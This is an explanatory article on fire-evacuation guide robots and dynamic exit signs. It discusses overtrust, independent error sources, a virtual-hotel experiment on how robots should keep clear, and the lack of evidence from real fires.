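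The human controller might catch such an error. Galea and colleagues report that the software gives the controller an uncertainty estimate for each plan. But the controller has to decide quickly, with one plan already ranked first, and some experiments on time pressure found that people in a hurry are more likely to accept a machine's advice. A quick look at the feed from the camera by the chosen exit would be a better check than the ranking alone.

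Some of the people who ignored the crosses in Barcelona may have checked the signs against what they could see. Checking protects people from a sign that wrongly marks an exit as closed, but it can also lead them through a safe-looking door toward a fire they can't see. The station trials did not include the opposite case, an arrow pointing into visible smoke. The closest evidence comes from the robot experiments, in which some people refused to follow a robot into a dark, blocked room or toward visible danger.

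A second source of directions can limit the damage, but only if it doesn't repeat the first one's errors. Suppose that a building's signs and its robot each give wrong directions in 5% of fires. If both get their route from the same planner, they are wrong together in 5% of fires, and their agreement is no extra reason to trust either. If they have separate sensors and software and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only

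0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of fires, or one in 400. Complete independence is unlikely, because thick smoke could mislead both.

Independent guides will also disagree more often, in 9.5% of fires in this example, and people then need some other way to choose. The on-screen comparison of robots suggests that people choose fairly well, although a conflicting cue also draws many of them away from a reliable robot. When a crowd ran the other way, a robot that had made no mistakes lost two-fifths of its followers, and one that had made mistakes lost at least four-fifths. An exit sign might have less effect than a running crowd, which is hard to ignore.

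### The case for robots that only keep clear

Another way to avoid misleading people is not to let robots guide them, which Zhou and colleagues argue for because of legal liability and overtrust. They still have to decide what a delivery or cleaning robot should do when the alarm sounds. Robots normally stop when they meet a crowd, which is safe for one robot, but several stopped robots can block a corridor.

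In one experiment in a virtual hotel, half of the 56 participants escaped down a plain corridor and the other half down one with niches in the walls. Each participant ranked four kinds of robot behaviour from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| What the robots did | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Moved aside, into niches if there were any | 1.29 |
| Moved toward the exit along the wall | 2.25 |
| Stopped where they were | 2.91 |
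| Took the shortest path down the middle | 3.55 |

When robots moved aside, niches increased the smallest gap between person and robot from 0.81 to 1.66 metres. When robots moved along the wall and ignored the niches, people felt more delayed than they did in the plain corridor, although their recorded movements were no different. Zhou and colleagues think people expect a robot to use an obvious space to get out of the way.

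The participants were aged 18 to 34, and each met the robots alone. In a dense crowd, robots that move with the flow might obstruct people less than robots parked along the walls.

The argument from liability applies to signs as well as robots, because a building owner whose sign puts a red cross on a good exit has also misdirected people. NFPA Journal reports that gaps in standards, technology and knowledge are holding back dynamic signs too. Overtrust is a stronger reason to treat robots differently, because people have followed robots after watching them fail. But nobody has run the same test with signs, so it is uncertain whether people would overtrust them too.

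When robots keep clear, visitors who know of only one exit lose a guide that might have shown them another. In a building with dynamic signs, the signs could partly make up for this by giving directions while the robots move aside.

### No documented use in a real fire

Published research reports no case of a guide robot leading people out of a real building fire, though one could have gone unpublished. Nayyar and Wagner wrote in 2023 that experiments during actual emergencies are impractical, as emergencies are rare and hard to predict. The known rates at which people follow guide robots all come from on-screen experiments, virtual reality and rehearsed evacuations.

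Dynamic signs seem closer to ordinary use than guide robots. NIST reports that they are already being tested in some "smart" buildings, which have sensors that monitor temperature and air quality. But the rates at which people followed the signs in Greenwich and Barcelona also come from drills without smoke or danger.

Wagner expects the first evacuation robots to be simple machines that might clean hallway floors on ordinary days and move to a nearby junction when an alarm sounds. The first evidence from a real fire may well come from a robot like this, which people working in the building would have watched clean floors for months or years.
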